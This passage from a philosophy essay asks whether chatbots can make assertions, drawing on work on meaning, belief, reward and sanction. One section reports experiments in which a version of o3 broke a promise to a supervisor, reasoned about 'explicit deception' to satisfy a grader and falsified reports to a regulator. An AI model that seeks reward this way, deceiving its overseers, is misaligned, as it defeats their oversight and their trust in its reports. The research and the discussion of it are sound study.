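This is too strong a description of all training on human ratings, since raters catch some falsehoods, but it fits well where they can't. Liang and colleagues' shoppers could see only prices, so a false claim about 5G could please them as much as a true one. Reynolds similarly predicts that feedback from human preferences will make a model's replies suit the conversation better before it makes them more answerable to the facts. The random reward in Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles was indifferent in a stricter sense, since it was the same for valid and invalid lists.

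Training on correct answers, by contrast, gives the highest expected score to the answer most likely to be true, so truth has a large effect on the reward. But a false answer scores the same as no answer. A model trained this way resembles the contestant in Owens's quiz, who has every reason to guess and is trying to guess correctly. The problem is that the model words its guess as an assertion. Hearers then assume it is in a position to answer for what it says, when its best answer may have a 30% chance of being right.

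The charge fails for the reward that combines correctness with squared error, because that reward is higher for truer answers and for more accurate reports of uncertainty. Damani and colleagues' results also show that the effects of training with this reward can carry over to questions unlike those in training, although the calibration error on those questions, 0.21, is still large.

An experiment on newer models provides weak evidence against general indifference to truth. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that versions of Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time when told to be truthful, and generally produced less reasoning text than when told to lie or to bullshit. If truth made no difference to how these models work, it would be surprising for bullshitting to take more reasoning text.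 But requests to lie or bullshit are also less common, and a model may need more text just to work out how to comply.

Most of the controlled experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer and trained each on a narrow task, but companies train their main products on many rewards at once. The experiments show what a given reward tends to do, but how indifferent a particular chatbot is to truth depends on its mix of rewards, which outsiders seldom know.

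### Evidence about functions and intentions

Experiments can bear on the selected-function theory because researchers can change what a reward responds to while keeping everything else the same. In the logic puzzles, the checked and random rewards were worth the same at first, but only the checked reward depended on whether the model's list was valid. This is good evidence that the lists' validity helps explain why honest answers survived. By the same reasoning, the shopping assistant's claims acquired the function of pleasing users, and "this phone has 5G" can fulfil that function even when the phone has no 5G. The parts of the assistant that represent the product data may still have the function of getting the facts right, like the state that represents Canberra as Australia's capital in an agent that answers "Sydney".

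Experiments of this kind cannot refute the view that a system's function comes from the purposes of the people who deploy it. On that view, if a shop uses an assistant to inform its customers, the assistant malfunctions when it invents a product feature, even if training rewarded it for doing so. The experiments can show how often it malfunctions and which reward caused the problem.

The experiments show less about intentions. Suppose a dishonest car dealer rewires a fuel gauge so that it reads "full" whenever the tank is more than half full. The float in the tank still tracks the fuel, but the dial now follows it less closely. If we treated the float's position as the gauge's belief and the dial as its claim, the gauge's Bullshit Index would have risen, although the gauge intends nothing. A system's output can therefore diverge from its internal state without any intention to mislead, or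 match it closely, as in an accurate gauge, without any intention to inform.

GPT-5-mini's behavior is more suggestive of a goal, because the model adjusted how often it answered based on the scoring instructions, as a person trying to score well would. But training could also have taught it to guess when a prompt asks for guesses and to hold back otherwise, without giving it a goal that either behavior would serve.

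## Whether a trained system can intend to speak truly

Bernard Williams spoke of his imagined machine as making assertions, but warned that the word needs heavy scare quotes. He thought that asserting something involves deciding to say it, and that what people decide to say may not match what they believe. The machine cannot be insincere, so it has no such decision to make.

Language models, by contrast, can make claims to which they assign a low probability. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained often did this when it said that a product had a feature. But such a mismatch does not show that the model decided what to say, since a rewired fuel gauge can also display a different level from the one its float measures, and a gauge makes no decisions. To count as an asserter by Williams's standard, a model would need something like beliefs, and its words would have to result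 from something like a decision about whether to express them.

### The attitudes objection

In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) describe a broader version of this worry, called the attitudes objection. If ants crawling over sand happen to trace the words "N'djamena is the capital of Chad", they have asserted nothing, because they don't understand the words and weren't trying to say anything. According to the objection, speakers must be capable of believing or disbelieving what they assert, and of intending to say it. They don't have to actually believe it, since liars don't.

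A stricter version uses Grice's conditions, but Dev's statement to Emma was an assertion even though it didn't meet them. Unlike the ants, which intended nothing, Dev did at least intend to tell her that the number of stars was even.

### Whether words need intentions to mean something

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that without intentions a model's outputs are not even false. Their argument has three steps:

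1. People could interpret any string of letters in countless ways, and the intentions of whoever produces it determine what it means on that occasion.
2. Language models lack the intentions this requires.
3. So their outputs mean nothing.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita thinks a flying animal is stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her hearers had good reason to interpret it differently. They extend the point to words that seem unambiguous, because a speaker's intentions also determine which language or dialect she is speaking. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and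 about footwear in Canadian English.

These intentions need not be conscious. If Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", that is enough for her to intend the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even this kind of intention. Before a model processes text, a program converts the text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whatever it means. Training then teaches the model to predict the next token, so they conclude that if a model intends anything, it intends to make that prediction.

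In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) agree that chatbots probably don't intend to communicate, but deny that words need such intentions to have meaning. In one of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. It would be bizarre to reply that the message meant nothing because the doctor had not intended to tell the nurse anything.

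Slips of the tongue show that people can produce words they didn't intend. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", because thinking of one word also activates related words, and her mind sometimes selects the wrong one. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a sound or string of letters is a particular word because of the process that selected it and the word's history. English has one word "racket" for sports equipment, which goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and another for noise, which began as an imitation of a sound. On this view, a speaker who says "racket" utters whichever of the two her mind selected, even if she intended the other.

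This account can explain Sita's mistake too, since her mind selected the word for the animal. It also weakens the argument from numbered tokens. "Racket" starts with the same number in every sentence, but a model then computes a representation of it that depends on the surrounding words. Training separates the representations "racket" gets alongside "tennis" and "serve" from those it gets alongside words for noise.

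Stone and Stojnić point out that criticism of chatbots' outputs depends on those outputs having meanings. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. People can call this reply false only if it means something. But a sentence can be false even if nobody asserted it, as the sentence in Dev's microphone test may be. Stone and Stojnić therefore leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything by its outputs.

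Stone and Stojnić's doubts about chatbots' intentions rest partly on how rewards work. A reward model, the program that predicts human ratings, scores particular texts, so it is not guaranteed to give higher scores to texts that express a given proposition. It might instead give higher scores to replies that begin with "yes". Intentions also commit people to a course of action, so someone who has decided to catch the ten o'clock train stops considering later ones. Stone and Stojnić think it is unclear whether a system that chooses outputs for their expected reward makes this kind of commitment.

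This reasoning has the same weakness as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model could intend only to predict tokens. Both depend on inferring what a system is trying to do from what it was scored on in training. Natural selection favoured Ana's ancestors for having surviving offspring, but when Ana says that it is raining, she isn't trying to have children. A chatbot also doesn't normally consult a reward model when it answers a user, because the scores are used during training. To find out whether it has beliefs or intentions, researchers have to look at its behaviour and its internal states.

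### Evidence of beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. If a model has a belief about an event, a single number, its confidence that the event is real, should predict its answers to many different questions.

Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each case, using 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced a higher result. Three of the questions asked how probable the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision.

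Many of the decisions were equivalent. For example, a bet that gains 2 points if a player is the werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if the probability is above one third. Two other questions used the same threshold, one by giving it directly and the other by making it twice as bad to miss a werewolf as to accuse an innocent player.

Smolin and Wilder estimated a model's confidence from its answers to some questions and used that estimate to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate for an area or a wording of the decision that the researchers hadn't used to fit their statistical model. The weaker models were much less predictable. They often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was worded as a bet, an effect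 that was largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

The capable models resemble Dev in one respect. Changing the payoffs changed which bets they took, but a single estimate of their confidence predicted their decisions under all the payoffs. The payoffs therefore seem to have affected the models' decisions but not the probability they assigned to the event. However, Smolin and Wilder did not offer the models anything for reporting a different probability.

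They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that models have beliefs. Consistency distinguishes belief from random answers more easily than from pretence. A novelist could answer all 16 questions as one of her characters would, and a single number might predict those answers just as well.

It is also unclear whose beliefs these would be. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked them repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. A belief may therefore belong to a model in a particular conversation, and the same model may believe something else in another.

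In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) compare language models with philosophical theories of the mind and reach a mixed conclusion. They find strong evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. From the model's internal activity, a probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

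Beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models' behavior in games suggests planning, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results are better evidence of beliefs than of desires, because the prompts specified what the models should treat as a gain or a loss. On Velleman's definition, a believer must have desires, so this gap in the evidence also affects the case for belief.

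### A child praised for honesty

If a model does try to say what is true, its training rewards presumably help to explain why. The same can be true of a child. Finn's parents praised him whenever he owned up to something. At the age of ten he tells his teacher that he hasn't done his homework, and there are several ways in which the praise could explain this:

- Finn tells the truth out of habit, without thinking about praise or about the value of honesty. The praise formed the habit and does nothing more.
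- He expects the teacher to praise him, and tells the truth to get the praise.
- Praise led him to care about saying what is true, and he would now do it for its own sake.

Praise is a cause of Finn's honesty in each case, but it is his reason only if he is honest in order to get it. We can't tell from his answer to the teacher which description is right, but we might be able to tell from what he does in other situations, as the table shows.

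| Why Finn tells the truth | A lie would earn him praise | He finds out that he told the teacher something false by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | He tells the truth | He does nothing unless someone asks |
| To get praise | He lies | He corrects it if he expects praise |
| For its own sake | He tells the truth | He corrects it |

Real children have mixed motives, so these are only tendencies. How Finn acts when a lie would earn praise is also informative only before the praise changes him. If an aunt moved in and praised his lies for a year, he might develop a habit of lying, but that wouldn't show why he used to be honest. For the same reason, experiments that retrain models under different rewards can't distinguish these explanations, because even a system with no representation of its reward would change if training began to reward something else.

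### How learning can supply reasons

The philosopher Fred Dretske used learning to explain how a system's internal states could be its reasons for acting. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, introduces the account with a thermostat. A drop in temperature makes the thermostat turn on the heater, but only because somebody wired the two together. Dretske calls the drop in temperature a triggering cause and the act of wiring a structuring cause.

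Learning can play the same role as the wiring. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes a bird that learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. A state of its visual system comes to control its pecking because that state occurs when red pellets are in view. For Dretske, the state thereby becomes something like a belief that there are red pellets ahead, and the bird pecks because of what it believes.

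On this account, a reward and a belief can both explain the same answer. Suppose training rewarded a model for true answers, and a state inside the model came to control what it says Australia's capital is because that state represented the fact correctly. The model then answers "Canberra" because of what it believes, and the rewards gave that belief its influence over the answer.

Dretske gives rewards a larger role in desire. As Ludwig explains, Dretske identifies a basic desire for something with a tendency to learn behaviour that results in it. So while Finn is learning from praise, he wants praise, even if he never thinks about it. By the same definition, a model seems to stop wanting the reward once its training ends, because it can no longer learn from it.

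Ludwig objects that people who ask why someone did something don't usually want to know how that person learned to do it. If someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we could still explain their actions by their reasons. The same belief can also lead to different actions. A man who thinks you have insulted him might hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, and rewarding one response can't explain all of these. The objection about learning seems right in Finn's case. If he said he owned up because his parents used to praise him, his teacher still wouldn't know whether he was hoping for praise now.

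Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, meets them. Its internal states came to control its labels because they correlated with pandas or other subjects. But AlexNet doesn't pursue any goal. Butlin proposes that agents must also have learned to produce outputs for the sake of their consequences. A program that learns a video game can meet this condition. It may learn to make a move that earns no points itself but leads to a position where many are available, because its learning method passes some of the credit for those points back to the earlier move.

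A base model doesn't meet the condition, because its predictions during training have no effect on the text it receives next. Reward training can change this, because rewarding a model for its final answer to a mathematics problem also reinforces earlier reasoning steps that helped it reach that answer. Models that learn to search files and run programs fit Butlin's description even better, since their actions affect what they see next. A model that learned only to choose between one-word answers might not fit it, because Butlin excludes systems that only learn which of several options brings the most reward. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that systems can reasonably be said to act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead.

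### Whether training makes reward a goal

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent that learned from rewards need not want them. Suppose that training rewards an agent for eating pizza. Turner calls the agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner expects even very capable systems not to be reward optimizers, because a reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and these processes need not involve any thought of the reward. Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a system directly from its rewards, without a model of its environment. These methods include PPO, which developers have used to train language models.

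*Two Notions of a Goal: Target States vs. Success Metrics* applies a helpful distinction to Turner's claim. A goal can be a state an agent tries to bring about or the measure of success in its training. Reward was the measure of success for a trained model, but the model may be trying to bring about something else, such as a working program or a true answer.

Turner's argument shows that a reward need not become a goal, but does not rule out the possibility. If thinking about how a grader will score an answer helps a model score well, training will strengthen that way of thinking too.

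### Changing what a model believes about its reward

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, each from a different point in its reward training. They then trained two copies of each version to predict thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents.

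One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing a task by any means, and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the documents had described only the grader, a model that followed it might have been assuming that people wanted the same thing. The documents left out how AI models behave so that the copies couldn't imitate a description.

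Each copy then received a programming task. It had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

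The two late copies had the same reward history, so that history can't explain why one broke its promise nearly ten times as often as the other. If the late version had kept promises from habit, or had cared about honesty for its own sake, the grader's supposed preferences should have made little difference. The best explanation is that it represented the grader and acted on what it thought the grader would reward. The early version had also received some reward training but was much less sensitive to the grader, which supports Turner's view that rewards don't automatically become goals. The change between the two versions counts against the stronger prediction that capable systems won't come to pursue reward.

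Breaking a promise differs from making a false assertion, but the researchers found a similar pattern when the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. They also varied trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set the grader against users, company leaders or an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any preference described in the documents.

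In an example the researchers selected, the late version recalled that company leaders would treat a broken promise as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would check only whether the tests passed, planned to make the promise and then use the tool anyway, and called this "explicit deception". Williams's machine could not do this. The difference between 87% and 9% is evidence even if, as a sceptic could argue, the written reasoning merely imitates human writing about deceit and didn't produce the behaviour.

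Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from another model that supports the same conclusion. Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the rewards it earned in training.

Models seem to differ greatly in how much a grader's preferences affect them. In a test of programming style, the grader's supposed preferences shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and that of a version trained to cheat on tests by 86. The corresponding figures for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15. A model may also pursue rewards when programming but not in ordinary conversation. And the method can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues the grader's approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

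A model that stayed honest whatever it believed about the grader might do so out of firm habit rather than because it cared about truth. Researchers would also need a test like the one in which Finn discovers his mistake. For example, they could let a model find out partway through a long task that something it said earlier was false, and see whether it corrects the statement unprompted and without training on similar cases.

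### Speaking truly for the sake of a reward

A model that tells the truth only to earn a reward can still intend to tell the truth, because people often intend something only as a means. The contestant in Owens's quiz tries to answer correctly because she wants to win a million dollars. She intends to give the right answer, even though she would give a wrong one if that won the money. Similarly, if a model has beliefs and goals, finding that it seeks rewards doesn't show that its statements aren't assertions. But it does give users less reason to trust the model when they don't know what it expects its grader to reward.

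However, it matters what the reward leads the model to aim at. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulators give whatever answer the evaluator would think true. A model that aims to do this may give answers that are nearly always true, and may represent them as true, without ever intending to speak truly.

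## Whether rules of assertion can bind an artificial speaker

Suppose Ana asks her railway's chatbot when the last train leaves, and it answers "eleven" when the train leaves at ten. Ana can fault the chatbot for the false answer, as she could fault a departure board. When Carla gave the stranger the same wrong time, however, she also became answerable for it. A rule can concern a thing without binding it. Parking rules, for example, are about cars, but they bind drivers, who are penalised for breaking them.

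### What puts a rule in force

If assertion has constitutive rules, a speaker can assert something only when those rules are in force. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for the rules to apply to a particular speaker.

A speaker may have to understand the rules of assertion to be bound by them. Williams and Bayne think chatbots may meet this requirement to some extent. Chatbots usually defend their answers when users challenge them, explain their grounds, avoid contradicting themselves, and withdraw answers that turn out to be unsupported. So they plausibly encode the rules implicitly, and some philosophers think people need only an implicit understanding. But a system can conform to a rule without being bound by it. For example, a lift with a weight sensor never moves when it is overloaded, but the safety rule binds the owner of the building rather than the lift.

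Another requirement is that the speaker commit to the rules. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti applies a version of this requirement from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on which communicative agents reflect on norms and change their conduct accordingly. Monti argues that chatbots adapt to what users write but don't reflect on norms in this way. But people seldom do so either when they make a statement. Dev thought only about his mortgage when he rang Emma, and he still became answerable for what he told her. If speaking can commit people without such reflection, the commitment must depend partly on how others may treat them afterwards.

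Rules of assertion may be in force because people enforce them. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, describes the norm of assertion as a social rule that people "embrace and enforce, however mildly or strongly". On this view, the rule can bind a chatbot only if people can enforce it against the chatbot.

### A thermometer that responds to complaints

Butlin and Viebahn hold that nothing can make assertions unless the agents it interacts with can sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. As Williams and Bayne set out the view, a speaker is open to sanction only if:

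1. others keep track of how credible it is;
2. it is sensitive to the fact that they do;
3. losing credibility is bad for it.

Butlin and Viebahn defend the third condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. Suppose it reads 25 degrees in a 20-degree room. People who notice the error press the button, and after ten presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, because its users keep track of its credibility and their complaints change what it does. But it is hard to believe that the thermometer asserted that the room was at 25 degrees, or that pressing the button punished it. Carla, by contrast, loses something she needs if people stop believing her, since she can no longer count on them to listen when she is telling the truth.

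Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the first condition, because users can track a chatbot's accuracy and consistency. Some chatbots may meet the second, because human ratings of their credibility shape them during reward training. But current models fail the third. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some property of itself or its surroundings, to have interests, and they see little reason to think that current models meet either requirement.

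If Ana stops trusting the railway's chatbot, the model's weights don't change. The railway bears the cost, because it has to pay staff to answer her calls instead. Within the conversation, the chatbot may apologise and check the timetable when Ana writes that the platform is empty. But this is like recalibrating the thermometer, unless the complaint also harms something the chatbot cares about.

Some newer evidence suggests that a model can care about something. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it believed its grader would reward. If acting on a goal is a way of caring about something, a low score might be bad for that model. But passengers like Ana have no control over the score, which would come from a grader. The threat of a low score also enforces honesty only if the model believes that the grader rewards honesty.

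### Whether a speaker needs something to lose

Cappelen and Dever use Butlin and Viebahn's argument to illustrate two replies to claims that language models lack something necessary for a mental or linguistic ability. One is to deny that the missing thing, in this case openness to sanction, is necessary. They recognise that this reply needs support, ideally a known case of someone who makes assertions but is not open to sanction. They add that no condition on assertion should exclude any person who plainly makes assertions, however unusual their interests or way of life.

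Clear cases of a human speaker with nothing to lose are hard to find. Suppose Gita, who is dying and has no friends left, tells a nurse that she once robbed a bank, and doesn't care whether the nurse believes her. The nurse's disbelief may not harm her on this occasion. But Butlin and Viebahn require only that a speaker can be sanctioned, and Gita has many interests that a reputation for lying could damage. Cappelen and Dever themselves hold that a person's life can go better or worse even after death, which makes such a speaker even harder to describe.

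Their other answer accepts the condition and argues that models meet it. They imagine a murder inquiry in which the murderer owned a gun, the evidence against Smith is strong, and nobody has checked whether he owns one. Detectives should conclude that he probably does, rather than accept a sceptic's claim that he doesn't and so can't be the murderer. Similarly, if ChatGPT plainly tells people that Paris is the capital of France, and telling people things requires interests, then ChatGPT has interests.

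This reasoning depends on the observation that people describe ChatGPT as telling them things. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, points out that it is just as natural to say that the printer "says" the ink is low. People may be describing ChatGPT in the same loose sense, in which case their descriptions imply nothing about its interests.

Cappelen and Dever also argue directly that things can go better or worse for a model. They think that ChatGPT has the goal of answering questions helpfully, and that how well any creature's life goes depends partly on whether it achieves its goals. They conclude that training ChatGPT on misinformation would make its "life" go worse. It doesn't matter, in their view, that the goal came from training, since children get many of their goals from their parents. They accept that a model's wellbeing may never be substantial.

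Even if this is right, losing *credibility* may not be bad for a model. Users who disbelieve a model's true answers frustrate its goal if that goal is for users to learn the truth, but not if it is only to produce good answers. Cappelen and Dever asked Claude about its goals, and it listed acknowledging and correcting its mistakes among them. But this is weak evidence, because a model trained on human text and rewarded for being helpful would probably produce such a list whatever its goals were. Whether anyone can sanction a model in Butlin and Viebahn's sense therefore depends on what the model is trying to achieve, which researchers have only begun to test.

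### Testing models on Moore's sentence

Researchers know more about whether models understand the rules. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models judge sentences like Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which is absurd to assert although it may be true. Eleven of the models came from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model answered both with and without reasoning first.

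The researchers chose 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and continued each in three ways. The ordinary version ended "but that's okay", Moore's version "but I don't believe that", and the contradictory version "but it isn't". The models judged whether each sentence made sense if a woman called Robin sincerely said it. Like human participants in earlier research, they accepted the ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often, and the contradictions least often. The only exception was Claude Haiku when it reasoned first.

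A model could have memorised that sentences ending "but I don't believe that" are odd. Zheng and colleagues therefore reworded the second half of the sentences, or put remarks about other gates between the two halves. No family of models accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals.

The researchers then kept the sentence and changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each pupil to read out the line on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has the line "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she is only reading the first half. As a check, the researchers also had Robin say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" in the same classroom, with none of it read from the worksheet. The table shows how much more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom than when Robin simply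 asserted it.

| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 points | +15 points |
| Moore's sentence, nothing read from the worksheet | −4 points | +10 points |

The classroom therefore made a large difference only when Robin was reading aloud the claim she didn't believe. This is good evidence that most of the models distinguish asserting a sentence from merely uttering it, as people distinguish Dev's phone call from his microphone test.

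### Which rule the models apply

Zheng and colleagues also looked for the rule behind these judgments. They described Robin in 12 situations that differed in the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. For 50 of the propositions, the models rated how likely she was to say the proposition was true, say it was false, say she didn't know, or utter Moore's sentence.

Two possible rules of assertion differ on what Robin may say when she is standing on a glass skywalk and has seen the inspection results, but can't help believing that the glass will break. If people should assert only what their evidence justifies, she may say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." If they should assert only what they believe, she may not say this, but she may say that the skywalk isn't safe. In situations of this kind, the language models nearly always treated the claim that the skywalk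 isn't safe as something Robin might say. The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the belief rule best overall, while the K2 models fitted both rules equally well when they reasoned first.

The researchers then reversed the task. They told the models that Robin had said Moore's sentence and asked how likely she was to be in each situation. A model that predicts people will assert only what they believe should rule out the skywalk, because Robin would never say Moore's sentence there. Many models didn't rule it out. The models' own ratings implied that Robin would not say the sentence in certain situations, yet they still treated 2% to 34% of those situations as possible explanations, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range rose to 27% to 58%. Counting each model with and without reasoning separately, only 4 of the 24 versions were consistent in all 12 situations.

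The models' written reasoning suggests why. Without context, the models cited a known rule in about 70% of their reasoning texts, such as the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence because of it. They did not work out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs in any of the texts analysed. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku cited the rule every time but rejected the sentence about half the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about certain sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger models might do better.

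The inconsistency is real, but it is weaker evidence against understanding than it looks. The models rated what Robin was *likely* to say, and a frightened person will probably say that the skywalk isn't safe whatever rule she accepts. Someone who hears a strange remark also has to settle for the most likely explanation, even if it isn't very likely. The researchers gave these two tasks only to models, so it is unclear how consistent people would be. Most people have never tried to work out from a general rule what others may assert.

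A more important limit is that every question was about Robin rather than the models themselves. An anthropologist can learn the etiquette of a royal court without being expected to follow it. The experiment shows that models partly understand a rule that binds human speakers, but even a perfect score would not show that the rule binds the models.

People may not hold chatbots to the usual expectation that speakers believe what they assert. If a chatbot replied, "Canberra is the capital of Australia, although as a language model I have no beliefs", many users would find the reply fussy but not absurd. The same disavowal of belief would be baffling from a person. If so, users can rely on a chatbot's answers without thinking that it believes them, as they can with an encyclopedia. But users may accept the disavowal only because they have got used to chatbots that disclaim beliefs.

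### Chatbots and toddlers

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots fall between full asserters and mere instruments. Many of their outputs have the function of describing the world. Chatbots also seem to switch between different kinds of speech, and users complain when a chatbot invents a fact but not when it invents a character for a story they requested. But there are serious reasons to doubt that chatbots fully understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, or can be sanctioned.

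Young children are in a similar position. When a toddler is asked what she did today and answers "Zoo!", she seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. But she may only partly grasp what she is saying and what her listener knows. She can learn from correction, as when a parent tells her that the animal she called a dinosaur is a rhinoceros, but losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. Williams and Bayne call such speech proto-assertion. A proto-asserter has some of the abilities that assertion requires, or has them to a limited degree. They think that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mixture of abilities.

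The thermometer meets two of the three conditions on sanction, which might suggest that it is a proto-asserter too. Williams and Bayne reply that it lacks almost everything else. It can't defend its readings, switch to another kind of speech, or understand what it displays. They think that if engineers added these abilities one by one, it would become less obvious that the thermometer wasn't a proto-asserter.

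Some philosophers object that speech acts don't come in degrees. A person has either promised or not, and Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, say the same of asserting. The reply that abilities develop gradually is convincing about understanding, and people also hold children partly responsible for what they say. But comparing chatbots with children doesn't settle who has to answer for a chatbot's mistakes. When a toddler misinforms someone, adults correct her partly to help her become a speaker who can answer for herself. A chatbot may already know the rules better than she does, as Williams and Bayne point out, but it seems to have no stake in being believed, and more practice at conversation won't necessarily give it one.

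### Speaking for someone else

Perhaps the railway made the assertion and the chatbot only delivered it. Philip Nickel proposed a view of this kind in 2013. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and responsibility for what she says traces back to her father. Nickel holds that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

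This works well for the railway, especially if it has told passengers to rely on the chatbot for train times. Green and Michel discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department takes responsibility for whatever the system issues, so it is natural to treat the fines as the department's own acts. But Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with general-purpose chatbots have no such principal. If Ana asks one of these chatbots about the last train, no employee of the company that made it has chosen the answer, and the company may never have committed to giving correct answers about trains.

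Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem for the proxy view, and Williams and Bayne agree with them. Someone who reads out another person's script asserts nothing herself. But a spokesperson who chooses her own words does make assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can hold her responsible if she misrepresents it. If chatbots are like the reader, the proxy view ignores how much of the wording and content they supply. If they are like the spokesperson, they need the abilities that the view was supposed to make unnecessary.

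*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that users have to hold the chatbot itself responsible to make sense of their conversations with it. It concludes that philosophers must either broaden the notion of responsibility or accept that chatbots produce no real speech, which would leave people without words for what chatbots do. This choice seems too stark, because Ana can ask the chatbot to justify its answer and still send her complaint to the railway, as customers often do with junior staff.

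### Pretending that the chatbot speaks

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, partly because chatbots lack communicative intentions. On this view, users who treat the outputs as meaningful are not necessarily confused, because they are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks.

Mallory draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what players should imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. Similarly, the text on a screen can determine what the chatbot's character has said, although nobody meant anything by it.

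Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He thought such behaviour was delusional. On Mallory's account, the secretary could have been absorbed in a fiction while knowing that ELIZA was a program.

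People can also learn facts through make-believe. Someone who knows that Italy looks like a boot can find the town of Crotone when told it is on the arch of the foot. Mallory thinks users can similarly learn the capital of Burkina Faso from a digital assistant by imagining that it has told them, provided the system is reliable.

On this account, the rules of assertion bind the character but not the program, just as an actor who plays a liar tells no lies. That explains why users feel entitled to say "but you told me eleven". Williams and Bayne object that the account makes the difference between a chatbot and a calculator too shallow. Mallory treats chatbots as better props for a conversational game, whereas Williams and Bayne think their internal workings really make them more like human speakers than calculators are. Fictionalism also has trouble with Ana's complaint. If an actor announces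 a false train time on stage, the audience can't complain about missing the train. Ana can complain, so someone outside the game must be responsible for what the chatbot says in it.

### An argument from respect

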